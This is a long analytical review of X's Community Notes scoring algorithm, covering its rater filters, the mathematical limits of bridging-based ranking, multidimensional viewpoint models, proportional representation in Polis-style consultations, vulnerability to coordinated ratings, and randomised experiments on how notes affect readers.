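The first run of the model produces provisional scores. The system then compares each rater's record with the provisional labels, drops raters whose ratings often differ from those labels, and runs the model again to get the final scores.

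The 2022 version kept raters only if at least 66% of their valid ratings matched the note's provisional label. A rating was valid if it was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours of the note's publication. Twitter used only early ratings so that people could not improve their record by copying a known result. It later widened the rule to include any rating made before a note's first label appeared. Raters who wrote notes also needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one, and an average note intercept of at least 0.05. Together, these filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

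Wojcik and colleagues wanted to stop "very low-quality users" from influencing the scores. Some of the people removed surely fit that description, such as those who click at random or reject every note critical of their own party. But the filter has no independent measure of quality, so it can only check whether a rater agrees with the first result. Suppose both camps like a note that misreads the findings of a vaccine trial. If an epidemiologist rates the note unhelpful, the filter counts that rating against them just as it would for a troll.

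Dissenters can differ from the provisional label on up to a third of their valid ratings without losing their influence, and notes that "need more ratings" do not count. Divisive notes tend to end up with that label, so people can take their party's side in ordinary political disputes and keep their influence. People who often reject notes that both camps like, or like notes that both camps reject, are most at risk of losing it. The test is crude for people with few valid ratings, because a single mismatch excludes anyone with only one or two.

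The filter therefore excludes both careless raters and principled dissenters. It probably also makes the final agreement look broader than it was, because the ratings of many people who disagreed with the first result don't count towards the second. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), who argue that consensus-based moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority view and would instead weight raters by demonstrated reliability. Comparing the excluded raters' judgements with those of professional fact-checkers would help to show how many of those raters were right.

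X has dropped the filter from its scoring models for single topics, though for a different reason. According to its documentation, these models work best without the filter because it removes too many ratings for them to make confident predictions.

### A continuous scale instead of opinion groups

Wojcik and colleagues contrast their method with that of Polis, which has to sort people into clusters before it can score anything. Community Notes places raters along a line, so it treats people at +0.05 and −0.05 as nearly identical, while a Polis boundary between them would put them in rival opinion groups. The model also doesn't require anyone to choose the number of groups, and it fits only the ratings people gave, whereas Polis fills in missing votes with averages.

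The two scores also treat lopsided support differently. A note that 95% of one side and 30% of the other find helpful averages 62.5%, as does a note with 65% and 60%, so under the simplified assumptions above they have the same note intercept. Group-informed consensus multiplies the rates, so the balanced note scores clearly higher, at about 0.39 compared with 0.29. Community Notes makes up for this only partly, through its limit on the viewpoint factor.

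Polis results are easier to check by hand than Community Notes results, because anyone can count the votes in each opinion group. A note's intercept depends on every other number in the model, including the positions of raters who never saw the note. Still, outsiders can rerun the whole calculation with X's public code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) did this and matched X's status for 99.7% of notes.

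However, a single line may be too simple. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because a second improved predictions very little on their small dataset, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add dimensions as more people joined, but all the scorers in use in 2026 still have only one. With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second dimension improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model, while a third added little. They interpret the second dimension, which is largely independent of left and right, as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

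This affects which disagreements count. If a left-wing and a right-wing rater both trust official statistics, their agreement on a note that cites those statistics counts as bridging. Two conservatives who differ sharply over whether to trust the statistics sit at the same point on the line, so their agreement does not count as bridging. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second dimension, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

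Adding a second dimension would not automatically get more of these notes published, because they had the same low intercepts when the researchers fitted two dimensions. Some of the notes may be less helpful. X would see from the extra dimension that the notes had strong support at one end of the trust axis, but it would still have to decide whether to count that in their favour.

### The system in 2026

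The 2022 model remains the basis of the system. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties and thresholds to reproduce X's core scorer. In an earlier one-dimensional fit, Andreou and Sirivianos found that the note intercept alone almost perfectly separated notes that X had displayed from those it had rated not helpful. The intercept separated displayed notes from all other notes less well, as one would expect now that X applies further conditions.

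X runs several versions of the model on different subsets of the ratings and then reconciles the results. The Core model covers places where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States, and an Expansion model covers places where it launched more recently (X, 2025). Each topic model uses only notes about one subject, and software identifies those notes using keywords and patterns it learns from those keywords. By 2026, the system also included models for particular groups of contributors and a newer method called Gaussian scoring.

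Some of the added rules use the reasons that raters tick on a form. If raters tick "incorrect" much more often than the model predicts they would, the note needs a higher score, and X may block it altogether. This is one of the few rules that bear directly on accuracy, and it is sensible because an accusation of error is more informative when it comes from people who had no political reason to make it.

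Another rule does count ratings on each side, but only to reject notes. It applies once at least three raters with positive factors and three with negative factors have rated a note. The note becomes "not helpful" if its average rating is 0.4 or less on each side and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. X introduced this rule in February 2025 so that contributors would see fewer weak proposals.

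#### Waiting for more ratings

The system updates a note's score as ratings arrive, so a note can be shown and later hidden. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes from December 2022 to June 2024 later disappeared.

To reduce such reversals, X makes every note that qualifies wait at least 30 minutes. A separate statistical model then predicts whether the note will lose its status, and can delay it by up to 180 more minutes. According to X's documentation, updated in March 2025, this model uses how ratings divide by viewpoint, whether they came in a sudden burst, and how contributors rated other notes on the same post. It can only delay a note, because the matrix factorisation still determines the final status.

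X tunes the predictions so that they hold back no more than 60% of the notes that eventually settle as helpful. That limit is high, so many good notes may wait longer than the minimum while the post spreads without a correction.

#### Coordinated ratings

Bridging makes it harder for one side alone to get a note shown, but a group could try to fake agreement by building up rating histories on both sides. The check for sudden bursts offers some protection. X has also announced a test that looks for notes that would otherwise be rated helpful but score significantly lower with randomly sampled raters, whom the group can't choose. The test should work best when enough sampled raters rate a note to allow a reliable comparison.

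#### Faster scoring

Critics have long complained that notes appear too late. According to *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), X responded to this criticism in November 2025 by announcing a pilot of a new way to combine ratings. The description fits the experimental "Gaussian Model", which X first tried on a random test group and said could bring out many more helpful notes. Andreou and Sirivianos list Gaussian scoring as part of the deployed system in 2026.

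In a separate experiment, X shows a limited group of people in the United States early previews of notes that have only a few ratings so far, but strongly positive ones from different perspectives. The previews conflict with the waiting period, since a note with few ratings is more likely to lose its status. Labelling these notes as previews seems a reasonable compromise if readers notice the label.

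#### Earning the right to write

New contributors have to rate notes before they can write any. Under the rules that Twitter announced in 2022, they start with a Rating Impact of zero, raise it by reliably identifying which notes are helpful and which are not, and can write notes once it reaches five. Authors whose notes repeatedly end up as "not helpful" lose points and may temporarily lose the ability to write notes.

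The requirement at first applied only to new contributors. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes an announcement that the requirement had improved average note quality so much that Twitter was extending it to everyone. Existing contributors could also qualify with a Writing Impact of at least one, a score they raise by writing helpful notes.

Like the rater filter, this entry test rewards people for agreeing with the system's verdicts, so a newcomer who often dissents may never get to write a note, even if the dissent is well founded. AI programs can now write notes too. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for letting them do so while human raters still choose which notes to show.

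## Mathematical analyses of what ratings can reveal

Community Notes attributes each rating partly to viewpoint and partly to the note's wider appeal, and it uses the second part as the helpfulness score. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone cannot determine how to separate the two parts. Infinitely many divisions fit the same ratings, and some of them produce opposite rankings of the notes.

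### One table of ratings, two rankings

The proof can use a shortened version of the scoring formula, without the baseline and the raters' leniency, which make no difference to the argument:

r = q + u × v

Here q is the note's quality, v is its political leaning and u is the rater's ideology. A rater with u = 0 rates notes on quality alone. Other raters rate notes from their own side higher than quality alone would justify, and notes from the other side lower.

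Suppose that every rater's ideology changes from u to u − γ, and every note's quality changes from q to q + γv. The new rating is:

(q + γv) + (u − γ)v = q + γv + uv − γv = q + uv

This is the old rating, whatever the size of the shift γ.

Gamba and colleagues give an example with two notes. Note A leans left and is the better one (q = 0.8, v = −1), while note B leans right and is slightly worse (q = 0.6, v = +1). Three people rate them:

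| Rater's ideology | Ideology after a shift of γ = 1 | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.20 | 2.60 |

The shift lowers A's quality to 0.8 − 1 = −0.20 and raises B's to 0.6 + 1 = 1.60. B is now the better note, but all six ratings are unchanged. The first rater's rating of A, for instance, was 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.30 and is now −0.20 + 1.5 = 1.30.

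The neutral position differs between the two versions. In the original, the middle rater is neutral and prefers A. After the shift, the neutral point lies halfway between the middle and rightmost raters, and a person there would prefer B. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so any method that uses only ratings must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

Misplacing the neutral point does limited damage, because it changes a note's quality score in proportion to the note's leaning. Notes with the same leaning keep their order, and notes with a leaning near zero, which bridging is supposed to select, keep almost the same score. Since X requires a displayed note's viewpoint factor to be between −0.5 and +0.5, misplacing the neutral point by 0.2 would change such a note's score by at most 0.10. A note at the edge of the permitted range that should score 0.32 could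 still receive 0.42, cross the threshold and appear under the post.

### Where the algorithm puts the neutral point

Community Notes produces a single ranking because its penalties on large numbers select one version over the others. The penalty on raters' viewpoint factors is lowest when those factors centre on zero, which moves the neutral point towards the average rater. The penalty on note intercepts (the notes' scores) opposes this shift, because moving the neutral point adds a multiple of each note's leaning to its score and makes the scores larger overall.

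Gamba and colleagues prove that the result is a compromise:

neutral point = s × average ideology of the raters, where s is between 0 and 1

The algorithm ranks the notes correctly if the average rater is neutral, but if raters lean one way on average, notes that lean the same way get a bonus. In the example, the average ideology is 0.5, and with equal penalties the algorithm would put the neutral point at about 0.26. Note A would then score 0.54 and note B 0.86, so B would rank higher even though it is the worse note.

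The relative size of the penalties determines how far the neutral point moves. In simulations with an average ideology of 2, the estimated neutral point was 1.69 when the penalty on notes was a tenth of the penalty on raters, and 0.04 when it was ten times the penalty on raters. By this reasoning, X's heavier penalty on intercepts should also reduce the advantage of notes that suit the majority. With a very light penalty on notes, the ranking would follow the average rating, which is suited to pleasing raters but not to finding the best notes.

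The theorem also requires quality to be unrelated to leaning. Suppose the raters are balanced but right-leaning notes really are better on average, perhaps because left-leaning posts contained more errors that month. The penalty on intercepts favours small scores, so the algorithm shifts the neutral point, which removes part of that difference. Gamba and colleagues' formula implies that a very heavy penalty would remove the average difference between the sides completely. The setting that best protects against a lopsided pool of raters therefore also relies most on the assumption that both sides write equally good notes.

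In the simulations with a balanced pool of raters, the ten notes that the algorithm ranked highest had about 99% of the total quality of the ten best notes. With an average ideology of 2, the figure was about 79%. That second pool is extreme, with roughly 98% of its members on the same side of neutral, and a moderately lopsided pool would do less harm. Even with balanced raters, the algorithm lost about 14% of the attainable quality when the researchers generated ratings from a different rule, under which people prefer notes close to their own position.

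The theorem covers only the factorisation, and it assumes that ratings follow the formula and that penalties shrink towards zero. It omits several features of the real system. X's table of ratings is almost entirely empty, and the company excludes some raters, combines several models and applies further conditions before it displays a note. Excluding raters changes the average ideology, so X's filter could make the bias smaller or larger. Gamba and colleagues have not yet tested their result on real Community Notes data, where nobody knows the true quality of the notes.

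One proposal is to fix the neutral point with outside information, such as notes experts have already judged or whether a note cites sources. The "incorrect" tags that X already collects would help less, because they come from the same raters. Comparing the viewpoint factor with other measures of ideology can show which way the axis runs, but someone still has to decide which point on it counts as neutral.

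### Why raters are not a Condorcet jury

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that majority votes become more reliable as a jury grows, if each juror judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of an 11-person jury is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%.

Gamba and colleagues compare their theorem to Condorcet's because both give conditions under which a crowd's judgement finds the truth. Condorcet's theorem requires jurors who tend to be right, and the scoring algorithm requires raters who are neutral on average. A larger jury corrects its members' random mistakes, but adding raters with the same average ideology does not correct an error in the neutral point.

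Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that Condorcet's assumptions rarely hold in politics. The assumption of independence is especially doubtful on Community Notes, because contributors earn the right to write notes by agreeing with the system's verdicts. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, model a contributor who weighs giving an honest opinion against the expected penalty for disagreeing with the verdict. In their model, the penalty increases conformity and affects people in the minority most, since their honest opinions are more likely to differ from the verdict.

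They then looked for this pattern around September 2022, when Twitter introduced the scores that reward agreement. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the match in viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The smaller camp's share of all raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Established contributors' positions also moved slightly more than newcomers', which suggests new arrivals do not fully explain the shift.

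The figures would also look like this if contributors had become fairer, which was the purpose of the rule. It is hard to tell from ratings data whether a partisan has learned to recognise good notes or to predict verdicts. If partisans are predicting verdicts, approval from the smaller camp is partly a guess about the result, so it is weaker evidence that both camps like the note.

Raters also differ in how much attention they pay to quality, but the standard model gives them equal influence on a note's score after subtracting the effects of viewpoint and leniency. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings, after the same subtraction, follow the notes' estimated quality. Raters who follow it more closely get more weight. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, this model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match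 the standard model's accuracy. The researchers had no independent measure of which notes were right, so the result shows that scores settle faster but is little evidence of whether they are correct. Because the new model also relies on ratings alone, it still cannot identify the neutral point.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose instead giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and usual leniency. Contributors who regularly disagree with the majority could then keep their influence. The method also predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm did. Goyal and colleagues are wary of using consistency to measure reliability, because a predictable partisan can look reliable without paying attention to quality.

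### One axis or several

Modeling disagreement along a single axis can also hide why people dislike a note. If half of the raters on each side trust official statistics, a note citing them appeals to that half and annoys the rest. On a left–right axis, it looks like a mediocre note with no particular viewpoint. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier, its intercept would be about 0.30, and the note would not be shown.

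Andreou and Sirivianos's evidence for a second axis comes from fitting the model with zero, one, two and three axes. Each time, they held back 2% of the ratings and measured how well the model predicted them. They ran the full comparison on 55.7 million ratings from July 2026 because X's public release had shrunk since their main analysis.

| Number of axes | Typical error on held-back ratings |
|---|---|
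| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second axis reduces the prediction error by about a quarter as much as the first. Prediction is the right test because any extra axis will appear to explain some of the data it was fitted to. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the second axis still accounted for half of the variation between notes but did not improve predictions.

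The second axis might still reflect the subject of a note instead of the raters' outlook. To check this, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, and used them to predict ratings on those two subjects. The first axis reduced the error on COVID notes from 0.384 to 0.335, and the second reduced it further to 0.271. The results for Ukraine were similar. On both subjects, the second axis reduced the error more than the first, left-right axis did, so people evidently have some other attitude that is consistent across subjects.

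Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that this attitude is trust in institutions, but that is less certain. They infer it from the notes' subjects. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, while notes about immigration lie near its middle, although they divide raters sharply by politics. They had no survey of what raters trust, and the second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test matched the main one only weakly. Region or language may also explain part of the second axis. X's regional and language groups account for 7.1% of the variation in active raters' positions on it, compared with 3.9% on the first axis.

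Goyal and colleagues defend using a single axis. They note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that a second has added almost nothing since the early 2000s. They also argue that extra axes could fit noise, because a typical Community Notes rater has rated fewer than 1% of all notes. The held-back ratings are good evidence against this worry, at least for two axes. The comparison with Congress is also weaker than it looks, because party discipline, which raters don't face, can align votes on a single dimension even when legislators disagree about several things.

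Even if X knows about the second axis, it must still decide how to use it. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule. Accepting agreement across either axis would be more lenient, and could allow X to publish a note that most people who distrust health agencies reject. Each additional axis also needs its own neutral point, which X cannot determine from ratings.

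### What Polis can guarantee from a few votes

Polis has even less information about each participant. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, people submitted 197 statements, but the average participant voted on fewer than 11. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* examines whether organisers can still choose a shortlist that represents everyone fairly.

The researchers use a standard of fairness from the theory of elections called justified representation. If n people vote and the shortlist has k places, then for every group of at least n/k people who all agree with some statement, the shortlist must contain at least one statement that at least one member of the group agrees with. In the town of 1,000 residents, a shortlist of ten would have to meet this condition for every group of 100 who all agree with some statement. Choosing the ten most popular statements can fail this standard badly. If 51%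 of residents agree with one set of ten statements and 49% with another, all ten places go to the first set.

Whether a guarantee of representation is feasible depends on how the software chooses which statements people see. Suppose the shortlist has two places, half of the voters agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree only with statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a shortlist of 2 and 3 leaves half of the voters without a statement they agree with. The software can detect this only if some people vote on at least two of the three statements. With 100 statements there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the software does not know in advance which pairs matter.

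This problem gets much worse for some longer shortlists. If the software decides in advance which statements to show, the number of different sets it must show voters can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of sets by 2,048.

The solution is to choose what to show next based on earlier votes. The researchers' algorithm keeps a provisional shortlist and shows each new voter those statements and some possible replacements. For each voter, a shortlist earns one point for the first statement the voter agrees with, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. A voter's agreement with a new statement therefore adds more to the total if that voter agrees with nothing else on the list. The algorithm swaps statements whenever doing so raises the total enough. The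 number of voters it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, provided that each person votes on more statements than the shortlist holds.

A normal consultation still has too few voters for the formal guarantee. The researchers' formula implies that choosing a shortlist of five from 100 statements, with 20 votes per person, could take up to about 6.5 million voters. Even that many would give 95% confidence only in a weaker guarantee, which covers groups only if they are twice the usual size. The formula has to cover the worst possible pattern of opinions, so ordinary conversations should need far fewer voters.

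Tests on 13 Polis datasets, each with between 87 and 1,000 voters, were much more encouraging. In 83% of trials, a refined version of the algorithm using 20 votes per person met a condition that guarantees full representation, and it came reasonably close in the rest. Choosing the most popular statements failed to meet that condition in 38% of trials, despite using every voter's vote on every statement. The researchers had to fill in missing votes with predictions, which probably made opinions look more regular than they are.

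They also removed statements that more than 60% of participants agreed with, because universally popular statements make fair representation trivial to achieve. If everyone agrees that safety matters, that statement alone gives every group something it agrees with. Justified representation therefore protects against bland results no better than group-informed consensus does.

### Representing groups and finding common ground

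A shortlist that is fair in the sense of proportional representation includes something that each sufficiently large group wants, even if everyone else rejects it. It can therefore look very different from a shortlist chosen by group-informed consensus, which is meant to find statements that every group can accept.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, illustrate the conflict with six users, three red and three blue, and room for three comments. One red user and one blue user like the same three comments. The other two red users share a different favourite, and the other two blue users share another. Scoring comments by their lowest approval rate in either camp selects the three that the red-blue pair likes, leaving the other four users with nothing they approve of. A proportional list would include one comment liked by each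 pair. If the partisan favourites appeal to only one camp, they score zero, so the proportional list's total score is a third of the first list's.

That is the worst case for a list of three comments. For a list of k comments, the score can fall to 1/k of its maximum. The loss is much smaller when people divide into a few groups, each with at least one opinion that all its members share. With two such groups and a list of ten comments, a proportional list can always keep at least 80% of the maximum score, because two comments are enough to represent the groups and the other eight can be chosen for common ground.

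Revel and colleagues also tested this on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. Choosing eight comments by cross-group approval left 15% of participants with no comment they agreed with. Requiring justified representation reduced this to 4% and lowered the cross-group score by about 6%. Most of the approvals were Remesh's predictions, and nobody tested how readers would respond to the new lists, but the drop in score seems small enough to make the requirement worth trying.

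*Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) studies a related conflict in elections. In an example with four voters and a committee of four, one possible committee has two members whom voters 1 and 3 approve of and two whom voters 2 and 4 approve of. Each voter gets two representatives, but the electorate splits into separate pairs. Another committee also gives each voter two representatives, but it includes one shared by voters 1 and 2 and one shared by voters 3 and 4, which links all four voters. Standard proportional voting rules treat the two committees as equally good.

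In this example, the second committee achieves both aims without a trade-off. Dong and colleagues prove that no voting rule can always do so. If a rule guarantees a fraction α of the greatest possible number of pairs of voters with a shared representative, and a fraction β of full proportionality, then α + β cannot exceed 1. A rule can guarantee half of each by reserving half of the seats for each purpose.

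Organisers of a Polis conversation can largely avoid this trade-off by publishing one list of statements that all groups accept and another of statements that matter to each group. The trade-off remains when space is short, as in a one-page summary for a minister or at the top of a comment section.

### Can a small group change the outcome?

A small coordinated group can sometimes change the result of the core Community Notes calculation. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) examined notes on X that had at least ten ratings but scored below the median. They estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of these notes above the display threshold. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also found in simulations that small groups could influence which notes appear.

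The 10.7% figure applies to matrix factorisation alone. The model leaves out X's waiting period, its predictions of which notes will lose their status, and its search for groups of accounts that habitually rate the same notes. It also uses a fixed set of ratings, so it leaves out how other contributors respond once a note becomes public. The proportion of vulnerable notes in the live system is therefore probably lower. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they know the system unusually well but also have an interest in its reputation. Selvam and colleagues report that X has since added countermeasures to its algorithm.

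The rater weights that Goyal and colleagues propose could provide further protection. When they added simulated coordinated ratings to real data, the scores of the targeted notes moved substantially less than under the standard model. Their theoretical argument covers only naive attacks, though, so it is unclear how well the weights would work against a more careful group.

The risk is probably greatest where few people rate notes. Small language communities often wait longest for enough ratings, but Andreou and Sirivianos advise against lowering the threshold for them because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, close-knit community. They recommend recruiting more raters in those languages instead.

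## Randomised tests of showing notes to readers

Twitter staff ran randomised experiments in 2021 and 2022, while they were choosing the algorithm that Community Notes still builds on. They tested whether notes change what other readers believe, since ratings record only what contributors think of a note.

### The Birdwatch surveys

Wojcik and colleagues recruited their respondents on Twitter. They drew random samples stratified by age, gender and activity, and left out anyone who already took part in Birdwatch. After a pilot in August 2021, they surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 (wave 2) and 15,935 in April 2022 (wave 3). Every respondent saw a tweet that a Birdwatch contributor had annotated, and chance decided which of three groups they joined:

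- The control group saw only the tweet.
- The treatment group saw the tweet with its note.
- The evaluation group also saw both, but answered a different question, which was whether the note helped them understand the issue.

People in the control and treatment groups first said whether the tweet was accurate. They then said whether they agreed with two statements, one summarising the tweet's main claim and the other the note's. The researchers compared the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the note, so the results probably understate the effect of reading it.

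In wave 3, people who saw a note were 26% less likely, in relative terms, to agree with the tweet's claim. The published regressions, which use the unweighted sample, imply that agreement fell from about 33% to 22% among Democrats and from about 27% to 19% among Republicans, so a note changed the answer of roughly one reader in ten. Strong disagreement with the claim was also more common among people who saw a note, at 44%, compared with 29% among those who did not.

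The reduction did not differ significantly between the parties, which is encouraging for a system that aims to reach both. But the same regressions imply that agreement with the note's claim rose much more among Democrats (from 38% to 72%) than among Republicans (from 36% to 54%).

The 46 notes in wave 3 differed slightly from those that Twitter would have displayed. The researchers accepted any note with an intercept of at least 0.30, although display required 0.40. They also removed three notes that contained factual errors, because of their strict policy against misinforming respondents. The survey therefore measured the effect of notes that had passed a check for errors, and a wrong note that both sides liked might persuade readers just as well. The researchers removed another 11 notes because they suspected that the tweets contained harmful misinformation or broke Twitter's rules, so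 the results may not apply to the tweets where a correction matters most.

### Agreement fell but perceived accuracy did not

Readers who saw a note in wave 3 were about as likely as everyone else to call the tweet at least somewhat accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people use "accurate" in two senses. Someone may accept that a senator's figure is wrong and still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. Consistent with this explanation, answers to the two questions were only moderately correlated in the control group (0.45), and less so among people who had read a note (0.29).

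Less favourable explanations are also possible. Respondents who saw a note read a rebuttal of the tweet's main claim and then answered a direct question about that claim, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The accuracy ratings also had little room to fall, since only about 17% of independents in the control group called the tweets accurate. Among Democrats, the share fell from about 28% in the control group to about 23% with a note, a change that differed significantly from the one among independents.

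The results therefore depend heavily on the question. Many studies of corrections on social media use questions about accuracy, and with those Twitter's own survey would have found almost no effect.

### Bridging against the supermajority rule

Only wave 2 compared the new algorithm with the old supermajority rule. Notes that the algorithm selected reduced agreement with the tweet's claim by 41%. Notes that passed the supermajority rule reduced it by 22%, the same as all the notes in the survey taken together.

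| Wave 2 | Supermajority | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the tweet's claim | 4,027 | 1,081 |
| Agreement without a note (unweighted) | 23% | 32% |
| Agreement with a note (unweighted) | 20% | 21% |
| Reported reduction (weighted) | 22% | 41% |
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 71% (±3) | 75% (±6) |
| Republicans who found the notes helpful | 35% (±6) | 47% (±12) |

This is weaker evidence for bridging than it first appears, because the two rules selected notes on partly different tweets. More people initially believed the tweets in the bridging set, and after reading a note, about a fifth of readers in each set agreed with the claim. The bridging notes may have been more persuasive, or they may have happened to be attached to claims that were widely believed and easy to refute.

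The supermajority rule also filtered out very little. It accepted the notes that 89% of the survey answers were about, compared with 24% for the new algorithm. Raising the supermajority threshold from 84% to 95% might also have improved the rule's results, but the researchers report no such test. If the answers were spread evenly over the survey's 38 notes, the 41% figure is based on about nine notes, so one or two unusually good ones could have raised it considerably.

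Twitter also used wave 2 to choose its algorithm from several candidates, picking the one that did best on informing readers and on broad appeal. Its wave 2 score therefore probably reflects some luck. When Twitter tested the chosen algorithm again in wave 3, the effect was smaller, although the lower bar for including notes may explain part of the drop. Wave 3 contained no notes selected by supermajority, the old rule, so it could not show whether the algorithm's advantage over that rule persisted.

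The helpfulness ratings are more direct evidence of whether bridging achieves its aim. Notes selected by the algorithm scored higher than the baselines by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. As one would hope, the gain was larger among Republicans, who had liked the old selection less, but the margin of error for Republicans is wider than their gain.

In wave 3, 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans found the notes at least somewhat helpful. Agreement among contributors on both sides therefore does not guarantee that most ordinary users on both sides will find a note helpful.

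All eight researchers worked at Twitter, which was preparing to show notes to everyone in the United States. They took precautions, such as training the algorithm before the evaluation and giving the analysis to someone who had not directly developed the algorithm. It would still be valuable for outsiders to repeat the wave 2 comparison, using both rules to choose notes for the same tweets.

### The test on the live platform

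Survey answers may not match what people do, so Twitter also measured behaviour. Between 27 July and 27 September 2022, it made 20% of its US users eligible to see displayed notes and compared their behaviour with that of a control group who saw the tweets without notes. About 2.4 million people in the test group paused on at least one annotated tweet.

Wojcik and colleagues report that people who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. The reduction was similar in each of three two-week periods. Quote tweets fell by 14–27%, and new follows were too rare to show a clear effect. In the period with the most data, 10,000 views led to about 42 retweets without a note and 30 with one.

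These are rates per view, counted once a note was visible. They do not measure the reduction in a tweet's total spread, because many people share a tweet before it has a note. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) study total spread with observational data in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. The test also does not show why the rates fell. Some readers may have stopped believing the tweet, while others may have believed it but not wanted to share something with a correction underneath.

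The estimates are somewhat less precise than reported, because the margins of error treat every view as independent even though one person can account for many views. Delays in Twitter's data processing also put some people in the wrong group, which would make the measured effect too small.

The live test provides much stronger evidence than the surveys do that notes change behaviour, because people were using Twitter as usual. But the control group saw no notes, so the result cannot show whether notes chosen by some other rule would have worked equally well.

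### Trust in the explanation or in the community?

Unlike a bare warning label, a note explains what is wrong with the post. Notes also come from other users, while warnings usually come from professional fact-checkers. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tried to separate these two differences in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 1,810 Americans through the survey site Prolific, and 52% of the participants preferred Biden to Trump. Each participant judged 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading.

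The control group saw only the posts. For the other groups, every misleading post carried a flag from experts, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real note that X's algorithm had rated helpful. The table shows changes relative to the control group, in percentage points on the rating scale.

| | Trust in the fact-check (0–1) | Misleading posts rated more misleading by | Accurate posts rated less misleading by | Overall improvement in telling them apart |
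|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 0.63 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

People trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert flag, so the higher trust in notes evidently came from the explanation. Trust in notes averaged 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.5 to 7.4 points among Biden supporters, depending on which side the post favoured, and by 2.3 to 4.2 points among Trump supporters. The gain was smallest when Trump supporters saw a note correcting a post that favoured their side.

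In a second experiment with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit community warning label to the notes. Average trust did not change, because a gain of 2.5 points among Trump supporters offset a loss of 2.6 points among Biden supporters. Using both experiments, the researchers estimated that adding an explanation while keeping the community label the same raised trust by 6.7 points among Trump supporters and 3.5 among Biden supporters. This estimate is less secure than the main results because it compares people from separate experiments.

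The study shows that people trust notes more than bare flags. No group saw an explanation written by experts, so a professional fact-check of the same length might have been trusted just as much.

Participants also became more confident in posts without a warning. This was justified in the experiment, because every misleading post had a warning. On X, however, most proposed notes never appear, so a missing note is poor evidence that a post is true. The overall improvement in the table counts greater confidence in unlabelled posts as much as greater doubt about misleading ones, which makes notes look barely better than expert flags. For the misleading posts alone, notes had a clear advantage.

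### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have found small differences between the effects of notes and full professional fact-checks. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 X users four false claims about homelessness, followed by either invented Community Notes or invented posts in the style of Reuters Fact Check. The average rating of how likely the claims were to be true fell from 55% to 47% with the notes and to 49% with the Reuters-style posts.

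Vu and Saling conclude that crowdsourced checks are as effective as expert ones, but their sample of 102 people was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. They also had no group without fact-checks, so part of the change may come from asking people the same question twice within a few minutes. The researchers wrote all the notes themselves, so none were selected by bridging.

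A larger experiment by Liu and colleagues (2025) suggests a similar conclusion. It tested several kinds of fact-check on 859 Americans and found no significant difference between community notes and professional fact-checkers, either in credibility or in how much they reduced belief in misinformation. This account comes from the *Findings appendix* of *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies by Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026).

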